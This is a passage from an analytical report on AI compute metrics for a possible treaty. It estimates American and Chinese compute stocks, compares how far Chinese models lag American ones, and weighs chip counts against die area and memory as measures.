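Developers then split their share of compute between research and serving customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. About $8 billion of this went to research and development, and most of the rest to inference. In 2024 it spent $6.8 billion, a larger share of it on research. Most of that year's research compute went to experiments and other work, not to the final training runs of released models.

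If OpenAI had used half its compute for research at the end of 2025, and a fifth of that half for final training, only about 174,000 of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents would have been training the next model. A developer with half as many chips but few customers could have matched that. Experiments still matter because they help researchers find methods that make the final run more effective.

Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but used most of it for research and training. Its spending has since grown faster. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The December 2025 figures may therefore understate how much compute Anthropic had when it trained Claude Fable 5.

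Utilization adds a smaller difference. Epoch AI says data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. One site could therefore use a third more power than another with the same capacity.

Training methods and software could matter much more than compute. The largest of the five compute estimates is less than three times the smallest, while Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency among the main developers' models.

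### China's compute and its lag

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Of the 2.8 million, 1.8 million are in China, and Chinese companies rent about a million abroad. In a comment on the article, a reader cites an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, or 800,000 if it is for 8-bit.

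The compute that China rents is the least certain part. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is roughly all that cloud companies could rent out after supplying the leading American developers, and King thinks the lower figure is closer to the truth.

King also puts the stock of the main American cloud companies at about 16 million H100-equivalents, nearly six times ChinaTalk's total for China. If capability depended only on compute, and the leaders' compute grew fourfold a year as OpenAI's did, China's lag would be:

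lag in months = 12 × ln(16 / 2.8) / ln(4) ≈ 15

Using the top of ChinaTalk's interval gives an expected lag of ten months. Excluding rented chips makes the expected lag longer. King projects that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, which would imply a lag of more than two years.

The measured lag is much shorter. The table lists some of the best Chinese models and the time between each one's release and the earlier release of the first American model with at least the same ECI score.

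| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First American model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1 month |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 months |

These lags are approximate, because an error of two ECI points changes a lag by nearly two months at the recent rate of progress. But none is close to 15 months. Several explanations could account for the difference, and they lead to different predictions.

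| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers rent foreign chips | The lag grows after the US restrictions of November 2026, mostly for companies that rent heavily | Too early to tell |
| They learn from American models and methods | They follow closely but rarely lead | No Chinese model has set an ECI record |
| They tune models to popular benchmarks | The lag is longer on less familiar tests | Mixed |
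| American compute mostly serves other purposes | The gap between leading developers is smaller than the gap between countries | Partly supported, but China's compute is divided too |

The evidence on benchmarks comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese. Epoch AI reports some evidence that their developers tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than closed-model developers do, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) could understate their lag. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts open-weight models four months behind closed models in general capability, while Epoch AI finds a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The longer cyber lag is consistent with benchmark tuning, but it could also arise because Chinese developers put less effort into cyber skills.

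These explanations matter for a treaty because some of the changes they predict wouldn't alter the national chip count. If the Chinese government moved chips from several companies to one developer, that developer could train a much larger model, but inspectors would still count the same total.

Researchers also disagree about how useful the rented chips are. ChinaTalk argues that network delays probably prevent Chinese developers from using them for large training runs. A reader replied that a foreign data center's distance from China shouldn't prevent training there. The reply seems right for a run inside one overseas cluster, but delays matter more if a developer combines clusters in different places.

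Counting the chips made in China may overstate how much they have contributed. Epoch AI found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. In 2025, developers often described Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented, and several Chinese companies kept their Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's Ascend chips for inference.

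This may be changing. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascends for some of the training of its V4 model, released in April 2026. But Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei didn't specify in its statement which stage of training they were used for. Pretraining V4 on Ascends would show much more about their value for large runs than fine-tuning it on them.

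### Die area and memory

Nobody appears to have published a correlation between a company's or country's total die area or memory and the capability of its models. Outsiders would have to calculate both totals from chip counts, so the correlations would largely repeat the one for chip counts. The argument for using either metric is therefore based on how the hardware works.

Die area is a poor guide to capability when chips come from different production processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second with 814 mm² of logic silicon, or 1.2 trillion per square millimetre. A Huawei Ascend 910C performs 752 trillion with about 1,330 mm², or 0.57 trillion per square millimetre. Under equal limits on die area, a country using H100s could have more than twice the computing power of one using 910Cs. Die area also includes logic dies that don't yet have memory and so can't be used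 for training.

Memory matters most for inference. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. For a single user, this sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

If a model uses 100 billion one-byte parameters for each token, chips serving a single user must read 100 gigabytes from memory per token. Eight H100s can read 26.4 terabytes a second, enough for 264 tokens. Eight 910Cs can read 25.6 terabytes a second, enough for 256 tokens, even though they have only 76% of the H100s' 16-bit arithmetic speed. With many users, the chips can read the parameters once and use them for several answers, so arithmetic speed matters more.

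Reinforcement learning has a similar need for memory, because the model must generate many attempts during training. As developers devote more compute to it, memory could become a better predictor of capability than it was when pretraining used nearly all the compute. This is plausible, but there are no published data to test it.

H100-equivalents can understate what some Chinese hardware can do. Nvidia's H20 counts as 15% of an H100, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better for inference because of its fast memory. China's estimated 650,000 Ascend 910Cs count as about 500,000 H100-equivalents but have as much memory as 1.04 million H100s.

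Memory would become a less reliable measure of compute as chips diverge. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese plants produce more, while its lead in compute per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. If a treaty allowed both companies the same amount of memory in 2028, Nvidia's chips could provide nine times as much compute as Huawei's.
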